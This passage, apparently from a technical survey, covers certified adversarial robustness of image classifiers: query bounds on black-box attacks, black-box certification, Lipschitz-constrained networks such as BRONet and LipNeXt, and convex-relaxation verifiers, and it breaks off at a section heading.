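### Which classifiers are hard to map

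Głuch and Urbanke conclude that a classifier resists query-limited attackers when its decision boundary has high entropy, meaning it is unpredictable. Their clearest example is nearest-neighbour classification, which copies the label of the closest training point. They place two classes on parallel lines of length m and train on about 2m random points. The classifier errs where one line has a long gap between training points, because the nearest training point may then be on the other line. The gaps occur at random, so an attacker who queries one place learns almost nothing about gaps elsewhere. They prove that the query complexity grows at least in proportion to m, though this result is for an attacker who must cause nearly all of the possible errors instead of half.

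A linear classifier on the same task would be far easier to map. Its boundary is a straight line, so an attacker only needs to find two points on it. Repeated halving locates each point to within a thousandth of the distance between the classes in about 10 queries, so about 20 queries are enough, however large the training set is.

Głuch and Urbanke's other example is a network with squared activations, trained to tell two concentric spheres apart. In earlier experiments by Gilmer and colleagues with 500 dimensions, such a network had an estimated error rate of 10⁻²⁰, yet changes of length 0.18 made it misclassify about half of all inputs. In d dimensions, its decision boundary is an ellipsoid that can be described by about d² numbers, so Głuch and Urbanke expect an attack with about d² queries to be possible. They argue that an attacker needs at least on the order of d queries. However,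 they prove this lower bound only for a simplified model in which the errors form a single randomly placed cap on a sphere, and they conjecture that it extends to the actual network.

Higher accuracy can also raise the number of queries an attacker needs. Suppose that a share η of inputs is vulnerable, the ordinary error rate is δ, and a retrained classifier would misclassify any given point near the data with probability at most Cδ. The attacker then needs at least log₂(η/(3Cδ)) queries. With η = ½, δ = 10⁻²⁰ and C = 1, the most favourable plausible value, the minimum is about 64 queries. For a network with a 5% error rate that is vulnerable on every input, it is about 3. This gives some protection, but very little against practical attacks, which can use thousands of queries.

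Randomness can also come from outside the training process. Głuch and Urbanke restate one of their earlier results as a universal defence that wraps any accurate classifier in a randomly chosen partition of the input space. This at most doubles the ordinary error. The attacker then needs at least g/(r√d) queries, up to a constant, where g is the gap between the classes, r is how far the attacker can move an input, and d is the number of input coordinates. For a colour image with 3,072 coordinates and an r of one-thousandth of the gap, the formula gives about 18 queries.

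### Why this is not a certificate

High query complexity does not remove adversarial examples. If the training set leaks and training is deterministic, an attacker can rebuild the classifier and needs no queries. A certificate holds even against an attacker who knows everything.

The bound also concerns the whole population of inputs. An attacker who wants to get one particular malicious file past a nearest-neighbour filter needs to explore only the region around that file, not all m training points. Głuch and Urbanke mention the number of queries per input as a separate question. Many deployed classifiers also return scores, which can reveal much more than a yes-or-no answer.

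Some classifiers offer no protection even against attackers with limited computing power. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?*, study inputs with n independent coordinates and classifiers with a constant error rate, such as 1%. Concentration of measure already implied that most inputs have a misclassified input within about √n coordinate changes (about 55 when n is 3,072). They prove that an efficient black-box attacker can find one, given access to the classifier's answers, the true labels and fresh samples. Neighbouring pixels in photographs are far from independent, so the theorem does not cover real images. It does show that attacks are computationally hard only if some special feature of the task or classifier makes them so.

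### Certifying a black box

A customer who buys a classifier may be able to query it but not inspect it. Its ordinary error is easy to estimate from a random sample. Its robust error is harder to estimate, because checking a single input may require many queries. Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2020) ask when a finite number of queries is enough in *Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations*.

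Suppose the customer knows that the classifier divides a plane by a straight line, and the attacker has an l1 limit. The perturbation ball is then a diamond, and any line that passes through it separates at least one corner from the others. If the classifier gives the same answer at the centre and all four corners, it therefore gives that answer throughout the diamond. Five queries per input are enough to determine whether the attacker can change the classifier's answer. To estimate the robust error to within 1 percentage point, the customer needs on the order of 10,000 inputs and 50,000 queries.

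Under an l2 limit, the ball is a disc and has no corners. The line may pass just inside or just outside the edge, and no finite number of queries can distinguish all such cases. Ashtiani and colleagues therefore let the customer accept any estimate between the robust error at radius 1 and the robust error at radius 1 + γ. Querying the corners of a regular polygon that fits between the circles of these two radii is then enough. A polygon with 23 corners fits for γ = 0.01, and one with 223 corners fits for γ = 0.0001.

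A witness set for an input is a set of test points where the classifier's answers always show whether the input is within the attacker's reach of the boundary. These answers give a sufficient and necessary condition for robustness, but only for the family of classifiers that the customer has assumed. If the boundary is actually curved, it can cut into the diamond between two corners without the five queries detecting it.

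Ashtiani and colleagues prove that a finite witness set exists whenever the ball has only finitely many smallest regions that can receive a different answer from the rest. For linear classifiers and diamond-shaped balls, these regions are the corners. The condition fails for the family of classifiers that each answer "yes" at a single point and "no" everywhere else. The customer can test any finite set of points and still miss a "yes" elsewhere in the ball, and tolerance does not help.

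Large neural networks can classify a very small region differently from the inputs around it, so without further assumptions, no finite number of queries is enough to certify their robustness. A verifier that reads the network's weights avoids this problem, but exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete.

Ashtiani and colleagues also connect attacking with learning. Suppose that for some family of classifiers, an attacker can find an adversarial example for every input that has one, using a fixed number of queries inside the ball around each input. If the family also meets a technical condition on compressing data and contains a perfectly robust classifier, then robust learning needs little more data than ordinary learning. So if robust learning in such a family needs far more data, no attacker can succeed on every vulnerable input with a fixed number of queries. An attacker with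 that limit might still succeed on most of them, which would be bad enough in practice.

### When a learner can ask about nearby points

Learners may also need queries if robustness means agreement with the oracle throughout the ball, because random examples provide too little information about the points an attacker will choose. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (Gourdeau, 2023) shows that without assumptions about the distribution, no non-trivial family of rules is robustly learnable from random examples, even if the attacker can flip only one bit.

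Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2022) prove in *When are Local Queries Useful for Robust Learning?* that letting a learner ask for the true labels of points near its training examples hardly helps it learn conjunctions robustly. Conjunctions are rules that output "yes" only when every bit on some list has a prescribed value. If the inputs are uniformly random and the attacker can flip ρ bits, the learner may still be unable to identify the rule after 2^ρ examples and 2^(ρ−1) label queries. For 20 flips, that is about a million examples and half a million queries.

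For example, a random input satisfies a conjunction of 40 bits with probability 2⁻⁴⁰, so nearly every label is "no", and each "no" rules out very few candidate conjunctions. A learner that always answers "no" is almost perfectly accurate on random inputs. But a typical input violates only about 20 of the 40 conditions, so an attacker who can flip 20 bits can satisfy all 40 on more than half of the inputs. The correct answer for those altered inputs is "yes", so the learner gets them wrong.

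Counterexample queries are much more powerful. The learner proposes a rule, and the oracle either confirms that it is correct at every point within a certain radius of a training example or returns a point where it is wrong. If this radius equals the attacker's, conjunctions become easy to learn. The learner starts with a rule that requires every bit to be both 0 and 1, so it always answers "no". Each counterexample is an input where the correct answer is "yes", and the learner deletes every condition that the input violates. With n bits there are 2n conditions, so there can be at most 2n counterexamples. For 100 bits, a robust error of 1% and 99% confidence, about 11,500 examples and slightly more queries are enough, even if the attacker can flip 20 bits.

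If the oracle's radius is even one flip shorter than the attacker's, the guarantee no longer holds. Suppose the attacker can flip 3 bits, the oracle checks only within 2 flips, and every training example is a string of zeros. One rule outputs "yes" when the first three bits are 1, and another when the first four are. Both output "no" everywhere within 2 flips, so no query can distinguish them. But they disagree on 1110 followed by zeros, which the attacker can reach. The example is contrived, and a learner may do better on natural data, but it shows that correctness within a smaller ball does not guarantee correctness within a larger one.

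For linear classifiers on real-valued inputs, even an oracle with the right radius may keep returning counterexamples forever, each closer to the true boundary. Gourdeau and colleagues get a finite bound by assuming the attacker has limited precision and cannot exploit very thin regions where the learned and true classifiers disagree. For a single threshold between 0 and 1 and a precision of 0.001, a suitable learner makes at most 8 mistakes.

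In practice, the closest thing to a counterexample oracle is the attack used in adversarial training. But the proofs require an oracle that can confirm the rule is correct throughout the ball, and a failed attack does not confirm this.

In *On the Computability of Robust PAC Learning*, Gourdeau, Lechner and Urner (2024) require only that some program can do the learning, however inefficiently. They construct families of classifiers that a program can learn in the ordinary sense and that are robustly learnable in principle, but that no program can learn robustly. They also prove that being able to compute whether a classifier is robustly correct at an input is neither necessary nor sufficient for a program to learn robustly.

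### Fragility that no efficient test can find

A dishonest trainer can exploit the difficulty of checking robustness. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser et al., 2022) shows how someone who trains a classifier for a client can plant a secret mechanism that lets them change its answer on any input by perturbing the input slightly. To anyone without the secret, the classifier appears to behave normally. Applying the idea to a robust learning algorithm produces a classifier for which every input has an adversarial example, but which no efficient test can distinguish from a robust one.

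If a test cannot tell the two classifiers apart and certifies the honest one, it will almost always falsely certify the one with the backdoor too. A sound test must therefore refuse to certify the honest classifier, even though it is robust. The result does not apply to every kind of classifier, since for a linear one the distance to the boundary follows directly from the weights. So a client who wants proof of robustness needs a classifier whose structure makes a proof possible, and cannot rely on testing whatever the trainer delivers.

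## How does bounding a network's sensitivity certify its predictions?

A network is easy to certify if its designer limits how fast its scores can change. This limit is the Lipschitz constant, the most by which a function can multiply the size of a change in its input. If this constant is small and the winning class is well ahead, a small change to the input cannot alter the prediction. Proving this takes a single run of the network. For ordinary networks, the known upper bounds on the constant are far too high to prove anything useful, so researchers build networks whose constant is 1 by design. The best of these can be certified on about 80% of CIFAR-10 test images, but only against very small l2 changes.

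### The margin certificate

Suppose a network's scores have Lipschitz constant L in l2. An input change of length r then moves the list of scores by a length of at most L·r. The attacker does best to spend all of this on two classes, lowering the winner's score and raising the runner-up's by the same amount. If each moves by t, the list moves by √2·t and the margin shrinks by 2t, so the margin can shrink by at most √2·L·r. The answer therefore stays constant within

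radius = margin / (√2 · L).

With a margin of 0.8 and a Lipschitz constant L of 1, the certified radius is 0.8/√2, or about 0.57. The smallest change that closes this margin lowers one score by 0.4 and raises the other by 0.4, which moves the scores a Euclidean distance of about 0.57. Brau and colleagues also give the formula for other norms. If L is measured in l-infinity, the divisor is 2L, because each score can move by the full amount L allows. For a two-class network with a single score, the radius is the absolute score divided by L.

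The condition is sufficient but usually not necessary, because L is the steepest slope anywhere. Suppose a single score is 0.4 at some input and falls at a rate of 0.5 along the shortest path to the boundary, which is 0.8 away. If the score's steepest slope elsewhere is 1, then L is 1 and the certified radius is only 0.4. With several classes, the certificate also allows for the two leading scores moving in opposite directions, although in a given network they may tend to rise and fall together.

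### When the certificate is exact

For a two-class classifier, the certificate is exact if the score equals the distance to the decision boundary, positive on one side and negative on the other. Brau and colleagues call such models signed-distance classifiers. Their score has a slope of exactly 1 almost everywhere, so the certified radius reaches all the way to the boundary.

For any two-class classifier with a decision boundary, the signed distance from an input to the boundary is a score with Lipschitz constant 1, because moving the input by r changes the distance by at most r. This score gives the same predictions as the original one, so requiring a constant of 1 rules out no decision boundary. If the classifier is robust at an input within radius r, the signed distance proves it. But computing this score for a trained network requires finding the exact distance to its boundary, which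 is hard, so designers try to train networks whose own scores come close to it.

### Why ordinary networks get useless bounds

The Lipschitz constant of a chain of layers is at most the product of the layers' constants. For a linear layer, the l2 constant is the largest singular value of its weight matrix, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch an input. ReLU has constant 1.

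The product of the layers' constants can be far larger than the network's true constant because the layers may stretch different directions. Suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Each has constant 2, so the bound for the pair is 4, but together they change nothing and their true constant is 1. Ten such pairs have a bound of about a million. Computing the exact constant of a network is NP-hard, as *LiST* (2026) notes.

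A tighter bound would not help much, because small changes in the input can sharply change an ordinary network's output. Brau and colleagues plotted the margin of an ordinary 56-layer network around one CIFAR-10 image. The margin was 10.2 at the image and fell to zero about 0.07 away, so even an exact certificate could not exceed that radius. If each of the 56 layers had a Lipschitz constant of 2, the product bound would certify a radius of about 10⁻¹⁶. A network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 had a certified radius of 0.24 around the same image, despite a far smaller margin.

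### Layers with constant 1

These methods build the sensitivity limit into the network's layers, whereas randomized smoothing imposes a similar limit by averaging over noisy inputs. The simplest method divides each weight matrix by its largest singular value. This makes the Lipschitz constant at most 1, but it also shrinks the smaller singular values. A direction that every layer halves is about a million times weaker after twenty layers, so it contributes almost nothing to the margin. *LipSSD* (2026), an object detector, keeps all the singular values close to 1 to limit the similar weakening of gradients during training.

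Orthogonal matrices have all their singular values equal to 1, so they preserve the length of every input. A penalty in the training loss can push weights towards orthogonality, but they rarely reach it exactly. Many designs instead compute an orthogonal matrix from unconstrained parameters. In BRONet, a network by Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, the formula is

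W = I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ.

This matrix reverses the part of an input that lies along the columns of V and leaves the rest unchanged. For a single column V = (3, 4), it turns the input (1, 0) into (0.28, −0.96), which also has length 1. For a convolution, BRONet applies the formula separately to each spatial frequency, because orthogonalising the kernel (its small grid of weights) does not make the convolution orthogonal.

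Residual layers, which add a correction to their own input, need more care. The layer x + ReLU(x) has slope 2 for positive x. *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (2026) describes a residual layer that subtracts the correction instead:

x − (2/‖W‖²) · W ReLU(Wᵀx + b),

where ‖W‖ is the largest singular value of W. With one coordinate, a weight of 1 and no bias, this is x − 2·ReLU(x), which equals −|x| and has slope 1 or −1 everywhere.

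*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) keeps the weight matrices orthogonal throughout training. An ordinary gradient step would move a matrix off the orthogonal manifold, the set of all orthogonal matrices, so LipNeXt instead multiplies each matrix by a small rotation computed from the part of the gradient that points along the manifold. The exact rotation requires a matrix exponential, which takes a lot of computation, but the steps are small enough for a few terms of the exponential's series to be accurate. After each pass through the data, LipNeXt replaces every matrix with the nearest orthogonal one to remove accumulated errors.

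LipNeXt has no convolutions. Hu and colleagues prove that a single-channel convolution with wrap-around edges preserves the length of every input if and only if its kernel has exactly one non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution can only shift the image and perhaps reverse its sign, so LipNeXt shifts some channels by one pixel and mixes channels with orthogonal matrices. Removing the shifts lowered its accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images from 85.0% to 62.2%.

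### Why standard attention has no finite constant

Transformers use attention, which computes a weighted average of all the tokens (the elements of the input) for each token. The weights depend on products of pairs of tokens, so the output is extremely sensitive to changes in the input when the tokens have large values.

No single constant bounds the sensitivity of dot-product attention for all inputs. Suppose the input is three one-number tokens, 0, a and −a, where a is positive. The first token's output is a weighted average of all three, with each weight proportional to the exponential of that token's product with the first. This output is 0, because a and −a get equal weights and cancel out. If we raise the first token slightly, the weights shift towards a, and the output rises at a rate of (1 + 2a²)/3. The rate is 67 for a = 10 and 6,667 for a = 100, and it grows without limit as a increases.

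*Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (2026) specifies that dot-product attention lacks a finite Lipschitz constant when its inputs are unbounded. Pixels have a limited range, so an image transformer may have a finite constant, but it can be far too large to be useful. Some designs replace the dot products with squared distances, but the resulting bound worsens as the number of tokens grows. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

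### What these networks can represent

A score function with Lipschitz constant 1 can represent any two-class boundary, but a particular architecture may be unable to produce that function. The standard example is the absolute value, which an ordinary network computes as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Keeping each layer's l2 Lipschitz constant at 1 requires dividing the weights of both layers by √2, so the output is |x|/2 and the certified radius is half what it could be.

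GroupSort, introduced in *Sorting out Lipschitz function approximation* (2018), avoids the loss by splitting a layer's outputs into small groups and sorting each group. For example, sorting x/√2 and −x/√2, subtracting the smaller from the larger, and dividing by √2 gives exactly |x|. The paper proves that GroupSort networks can approximate any Lipschitz function when the limits on their weights use the l-infinity norm, but leaves the l2 case open. ReLU can also work in l2 with the right residual layers, since the subtracting layer described above already produces −|x|. *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets* (2025) proves that such networks can approximate any single-output function with Lipschitz constant 1 on a bounded region.

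The choice of activation probably matters less in practice than these results suggest. *1-Lipschitz Neural Networks are more expressive with N-Activations* (2023) gives a simple function that networks built with ReLU, pairwise sorting or absolute values cannot fit, but notes that a more expressive network does not necessarily have higher certified accuracy. In LipNeXt, replacing pairwise sorting with a tuned alternative raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 by only half a percentage point.

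For l-infinity changes, the restriction is much more serious. *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (2022) considers inputs with d coordinates, each 0 or 1, and labels that depend only on the number of ones. Any two different inputs are at l-infinity distance 1, so some classifier is robust at every radius below ½. But for every such labelling rule that uses both labels, there is a dataset on which no standard Lipschitz network can certify a radius above 1/(2d). For 784 pixels, that is about 0.0006. GroupSort avoids this limit because it compares coordinates instead of treating each one separately.

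An l2 certificate converted to l-infinity is too weak to replace a direct l-infinity certificate. On a CIFAR-10 image, an l2 radius of 36/255 covers only l-infinity changes of less than one brightness level.

### Training for large margins

A network with Lipschitz constant 1 can still have tiny margins, so training has to reward large margins as well as correct answers. A common method subtracts an offset from the true class's score before computing the loss. For a target radius of 36/255, the offset is √2 × 36/255, or about 0.2, so the true class's score has to exceed every other score by at least that much to stay highest after the subtraction.

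Prach and Lampert (*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, 2024) trained one architecture with Lipschitz constant 1 on CIFAR-10, using two settings of the same loss. One setting gave 93.2% accuracy on unaltered images and no certified accuracy at radius 36/255. The other gave 76.8% accuracy on unaltered images and 61.7% certified accuracy at the same radius.

A network whose scores can change only slowly also cannot have a large margin on every image at once. BRONet's loss therefore gives less weight to images that already have a large margin. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, this raised the median certified radius from 0.258 to 0.284.

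### Certified accuracy on photographs

The table gives the best reported results for BRONet and LipNeXt on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs in 1,000 classes. "Clean" means accuracy on unaltered images, and the radii are measured in the l2 norm.

| Dataset and network | Parameters | Generated training images | Clean | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
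| CIFAR-10, BRONet | 68 million | no | 81.6% | 70.6% | 42.5% |
| CIFAR-10, LipNeXt | 256 million | no | 85.0% | 73.2% | 43.3% |
| CIFAR-10, BRONet | 68 million | yes | 87.2% | 78.3% | 54.5% |
| CIFAR-10, LipNeXt | 512 million | yes | 92.7% | 81.7% | 55.8% |
| ImageNet, BRONet | 86 million | yes | 52.3% | 40.7% | 21.6% |
| ImageNet, LipNeXt | 2 billion | no | 57.0% | 41.2% | not reported |

The largest CIFAR-10 model has 68.6% certified accuracy at a distance of 72/255, or about 0.28. The ordinary network that Paiton and colleagues attacked kept 1.9% of its accuracy at a slightly smaller distance. These certificates assume exact arithmetic, but deployed networks round their numbers.

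LipNeXt has over twenty times as many parameters as BRONet but leads it by only half a point on ImageNet at radius 36/255, though BRONet used two million generated images. The advantage of scale is clearer at radius 1, where a separately trained LipNeXt has 22.4% certified accuracy, compared with 14.2% for an earlier network with 51 million parameters. This LipNeXt's clean accuracy is only 41.0%.

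On CIFAR-10 without generated images, a larger network can have lower certified accuracy. Increasing LipNeXt from 64 to 256 million parameters raised certified accuracy at radius 36/255 by two percentage points but lowered it at 108/255 from 45.9% to 43.3%. Hu and colleagues attribute the declines they saw as they scaled up further to overfitting on the small training set.

### How many parameters a smooth fit needs

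Bubeck and Sellke's universal law of robustness gives a theoretical reason to expect robust networks to be large. Suppose a network with p parameters is trained on n examples in d dimensions, and the labels contain some random noise. If the network fits the labels more closely than the noise level, its Lipschitz constant must be at least of order √(nd/p). A constant near 1 therefore requires about n·d parameters, whereas about n are enough to fit the data.

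The proof assumes isoperimetry, which means that any function with a small Lipschitz constant L takes nearly the same value on almost all inputs. The probability that such a function matches the noise in n labels shrinks exponentially in nd/L². The number of different functions that a network with p parameters can represent grows roughly exponentially in p, so one of them is likely to match the noise only if p is at least about nd/L².

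The factor d depends on how strongly the data concentrate. Peter (2026), in *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates*, proves a version for data with weaker, exponential concentration. The lower bound is smaller if the network's complexity greatly exceeds n. If that complexity is close to the number of parameters, a Lipschitz constant near 1 requires only about n√d parameters. *A Law of Robustness Beyond Isoperimetry* (2023) assumes only that the data are bounded, and its lower bound of √(n/p) does not depend on d. The last column uses CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images and 3,072 coordinates and ignores constants and logarithms.

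| Assumption about the data | Parameters needed for a constant near 1 | At CIFAR-10's size |
|---|---|---|
| Concentrated like a Gaussian | n·d | 154 million |
| Exponentially concentrated | n·√d | 2.8 million |
| Bounded | n | 50,000 |

Nobody has shown which row applies to photographs. The law also assumes inputs of length about 1, but a typical CIFAR-10 image with pixels between 0 and 1 is more than 20 times as long. A Lipschitz constant of 1 on raw pixels is therefore a much weaker requirement than a constant of 1 on inputs of the length the law assumes, and the table does not give a minimum size for LipNeXt.

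The law also requires that the weights not be astronomically large. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (2026) removes this condition for two-layer ReLU networks, though its bound is weaker by a logarithmic factor. Bubeck and Sellke had already built three-layer networks with unbounded weights that violate the law. Having enough parameters is necessary but not sufficient, because a network of any size can still have a huge Lipschitz constant.

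### How much more data would help

Researchers disagree about whether current networks lack capacity or data. *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* (Hu, Leino and colleagues, 2023) found that the leading Lipschitz networks tended to underfit, and improved results by adding both capacity and generated images. Prach and Lampert trained networks with Lipschitz constant 1 for 3,000 passes through CIFAR-10 without varying the images. One network reached almost perfect certified accuracy on the training images even at radius 1, but did much worse on test images, so capacity is probably not the main obstacle on CIFAR-10. Capacity may still matter on ImageNet, where larger versions of LipNeXt kept improving.

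Prach and Lampert then trained on subsets of CIFAR-10 of different sizes. Each doubling of the data added about 5 percentage points of certified accuracy at radius 36/255. More training time on the same data helped much less.

They also construct a task in which robust learning needs an enormous amount of data. Each input has 22 coordinates equal to 1 or −1, and an arbitrary rule assigns a label to each of the roughly 4.2 million combinations. As in Bubeck and colleagues' tasks, an extra coordinate reveals the label, but an attacker can erase it. A robust classifier therefore has to learn the rule. Since 50,000 examples cover at most 1.2% of the combinations, a classifier trained on them has a robust accuracy below 51% on average over all rules. The earlier counting argument that robust learning needs little data does not help here because the number of possible rules is astronomically large.

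CIFAR-10 somewhat resembles this task. When Prach and Lampert removed the 512 directions along which the images vary most, only 2% of the variation remained, yet an ordinary network still reached 85% accuracy. A robust classifier cannot use patterns that faint. When they removed only the 17th to 512th of these directions, an ordinary network reached 86%, but certified accuracy fell from 62% on the full images to 35%.

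The gain of 5 points per doubling cannot continue indefinitely, and generated images seem to help less than real ones. Adding 4 million generated images to CIFAR-10's 50,000 is more than six doublings, but it raised BRONet's certified accuracy at 36/255 by only about 8 points. Prach and Lampert also saw the gains shrink when they added generated images without enlarging the network, and suggest that the images' quality may be part of the reason.

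## How do verifiers prove robustness, and when do they fail on robust inputs?

To certify a network that has no built-in limit on its sensitivity, a verifier bounds how far the predicted class's lead can fall anywhere in the ball. Fast bounds are often too loose to prove that a robust input is robust, while exact methods can take exponential time. Researchers therefore train networks to be easier to verify, but this lowers accuracy. On CIFAR-10, recent ReLU networks have a certified accuracy of about 66% at an l-infinity radius of 2/255 and about 36% at 8/255.

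### Searching for a negative margin

To test whether an input is robust, a verifier searches the ball for a point where some other class scores at least as high as the predicted class. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) showed that this kind of search is NP-complete for ReLU networks. Running the network once is enough to check a candidate point, but unless P equals NP, no algorithm can always find such a point or rule one out in polynomial time.

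ReLU neurons make the search difficult. Each is either active and passes its input on unchanged, or inactive and outputs zero. Once the state of every neuron is fixed, the network is linear and the search becomes a linear program, which solvers handle quickly. But n neurons have up to 2ⁿ combinations of states.

NP-completeness is a worst-case result, so it does not imply that any particular network is hard to verify. If a neuron's input keeps the same sign throughout the ball, the neuron is stable, and the verifier has to consider only one of its two states. If only 20 of 300 neurons are unstable, at most about a million combinations of states remain. Katz and colleagues proved several properties of 45 prototype networks for aircraft collision avoidance, each with 300 ReLU neurons, and found that the search could ignore many of the neurons. Finding the smallest adversarial change for a network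 of this size could still take hours. Designers can also choose networks that are easy to certify, such as those with a Lipschitz constant of 1.

### One small network, three attempts at a proof

Suppose a classifier's margin is 1.5 − f(x), where

f(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x),

and the ball is the interval from −1 to 1. Since f(x) is just |x|, it never exceeds 1 and the margin never falls below 0.5. The verifier sees only the two neurons, however, and has to prove that their sum stays below 1.5.

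Interval propagation computes a lower and an upper bound for each neuron, one layer at a time. Both x and −x lie between −1 and 1, so each neuron's output lies between 0 and 1, and the sum lies between 0 and 2. The proof fails because the upper bound, 2, is more than 1.5. The sum could reach 2 only if x were 1 and −1 at once, but intervals do not record that both neurons depend on the same x.

A linear relaxation does keep track of this. If a neuron's input z ranges from l to u, with l negative and u positive, its output is at least 0, at least z, and at most

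u(z − l)/(u − l).

These three lines enclose a triangle. Here l is −1 and u is 1, so the upper line is (z + 1)/2. When we add the upper lines for both neurons, the x terms cancel and we get (x + 1)/2 + (−x + 1)/2 = 1, so the proof succeeds.

Solving a linear program with a triangle for every neuron takes too long for large networks. CROWN and similar methods keep only one lower line and one upper line per neuron. They start from the margin and substitute these lines backwards, layer by layer, until they have a linear function of the input. The dual-norm formula for linear classifiers then gives the minimum of that function over the ball.

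The third approach splits the interval at 0. When x lies between 0 and 1, the second neuron outputs 0 and the first at most 1, so interval propagation gives a bound of 1. The other half works the same way. Interval bounds therefore succeed on each half, although they fail on the whole interval.

Branch-and-bound repeats this step on pieces of the input region. If the bound on a piece is too loose, the verifier picks an unstable neuron and splits the piece into one where the neuron's input is at most 0 and one where it is at least 0. It stops when it has proved every piece robust or found a counterexample. The method is complete if its linear relaxations include the conditions added by the splits, because the network is linear on any piece where every neuron is stable. In the worst case, however, it has to examine exponentially many pieces.

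### What relaxations cannot prove

Without splitting, a relaxation cannot prove some true statements, however long it runs. For example, the larger of two numbers x₁ and x₂ between 0 and 1 equals x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂). This is never more than 1, but the triangle's upper line gives a bound of (x₁ + x₂ + 1)/2, which is 1.5 when both numbers are 1. The triangle is already the smallest convex region that contains all of the neuron's possible input-output pairs, so more computation on that neuron alone cannot tighten it.

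*A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) proved that a large family of verifiers, including many that start from a dual form of the problem, cannot give tighter bounds than the triangle relaxation. The team used more than 22 CPU-years to compute the best bounds this family can give for a range of MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. These bounds were only slightly better than those from an existing fast method. The smallest successful attacks were still 1.5 to 5 times as large as the certified radius. Weak attacks might explain part of that gap, but the relaxations' bounds on robust error were also far from the exact value where a complete verifier could compute it.

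A verifier can get past this barrier by relaxing a neuron together with all of its inputs. In the example, ReLU(x₁ − x₂) is at most 1 − x₂ because x₁ is at most 1, and adding x₂ gives the exact bound of 1. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) developed such a relaxation. Its fast version proved more inputs robust than the strongest possible triangle-based method.

Relaxing whole layers jointly is stronger still, but Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, proved that it also fails on some networks. In the first example, at least one of the two neurons, ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), is always 0, so the pairs they can output form an L shape. The smallest convex set containing the L is a triangle, which includes the impossible pair (½, ½). If the next layers output the smaller of the two numbers, the true output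 is always 0, but at (½, ½) it would be ½. Therefore, no convex relaxation that works layer by layer can prove an upper bound below ½. If the last layer multiplies the output by 1,000, the error grows to 500.

Mao and colleagues extend the result to relaxations that treat any fixed fraction of the layers jointly. A relaxation of the entire network at once is exact, but it is as hard to compute as the original problem.

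Splitting at 0 solves this example too, since each half of the L is a straight line, which is already convex. In the worst case, branch-and-bound needs no more pieces with the strongest layerwise relaxation than with triangles, and Mao and colleagues give an example where it needs exponentially fewer than a common triangle-type method. However, each piece takes longer to bound, so it is unclear whether this would save time on real networks.

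### Failing on one network or on every network

A method that cannot certify one network may still be able to certify another that computes the same function. For example, the network that outputs the smaller of ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) always outputs 0, so it computes the same function as a network that ignores its input and outputs 0. Even interval propagation is exact for the second network.

Mao and colleagues prove more generally that every continuous piecewise linear function on a bounded region can be represented by a ReLU network for which the strongest layerwise relaxation gives exact output bounds. Their construction adds layers that clip the output to its true range. The designer must therefore already know the range that the verifier is supposed to compute, so the construction isn't a practical way to build certifiable networks.

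For weaker relaxations, the limit can apply to every network that computes a given function. Mao and colleagues cite an earlier proof that the triangle relaxation cannot compute exact bounds for any ReLU network that outputs the larger of two numbers. Still, a certificate rarely needs exact bounds. An upper bound of 1.5 proves that the larger number is below 2, even if its true maximum is lower.

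*The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (Mirman, Baader and Vechev, 2021) proves two results about interval propagation. First, for any network that classifies three points, some true statement about those points has no interval proof. The statement can depend on the network, so a different network might allow the proof. Second, for any radius below 1, there is a set of points separated by distance 2 on which interval propagation cannot prove robustness at that radius for any network with one hidden layer. The points are more than two radii apart, so a robust classifier exists. This second result leaves open whether a deeper network or a tighter bound would allow a certificate.

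### Why loose bounds can train better networks

Adversarial training produces networks that resist attacks but are very hard to verify. Certified training instead uses a verifier to compute, for each image, a lower bound on the margins over the ball, and trains the network as if the attacker could achieve that bound. This penalises fragile predictions as well as robust ones that are hard to verify.

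Interval bounds have worked best for training networks, even though other bounds are tighter. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) summarises earlier work that attributes this to optimisation, since tighter relaxations tend to make the training loss less smooth. For example, CROWN usually bounds a neuron's output from below by either 0 or the neuron's input z, whichever leaves the smaller region between the lower and upper bounds. If z ranges from −1 to 0.99, CROWN picks 0, and the lower bound on the output is 0. If z ranges from −1 to 1.01, it picks z, and the lower bound drops to −1. The interval bounds barely change between these two cases.

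Interval bounds are very loose for ordinary networks, but training a network to keep them small can make them fairly tight. This training lowers accuracy because it rules out many good classifiers whose interval bounds are loose.

Newer methods reduce this price by mixing two losses:

(1 − α) × loss under attack + α × loss from interval bounds.

The attack gives a lower bound on the worst possible loss and the intervals give an upper bound, so the mixture of the two may be higher or lower than the true value. The certificates are still sound because a separate verifier checks the network after training. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) adds an adversarially trained teacher network and trains the new network to match its internal features. Melis and colleagues instead train the new network to match the teacher's output probabilities, even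 on attacked images.

### Certified and empirical accuracy on CIFAR-10

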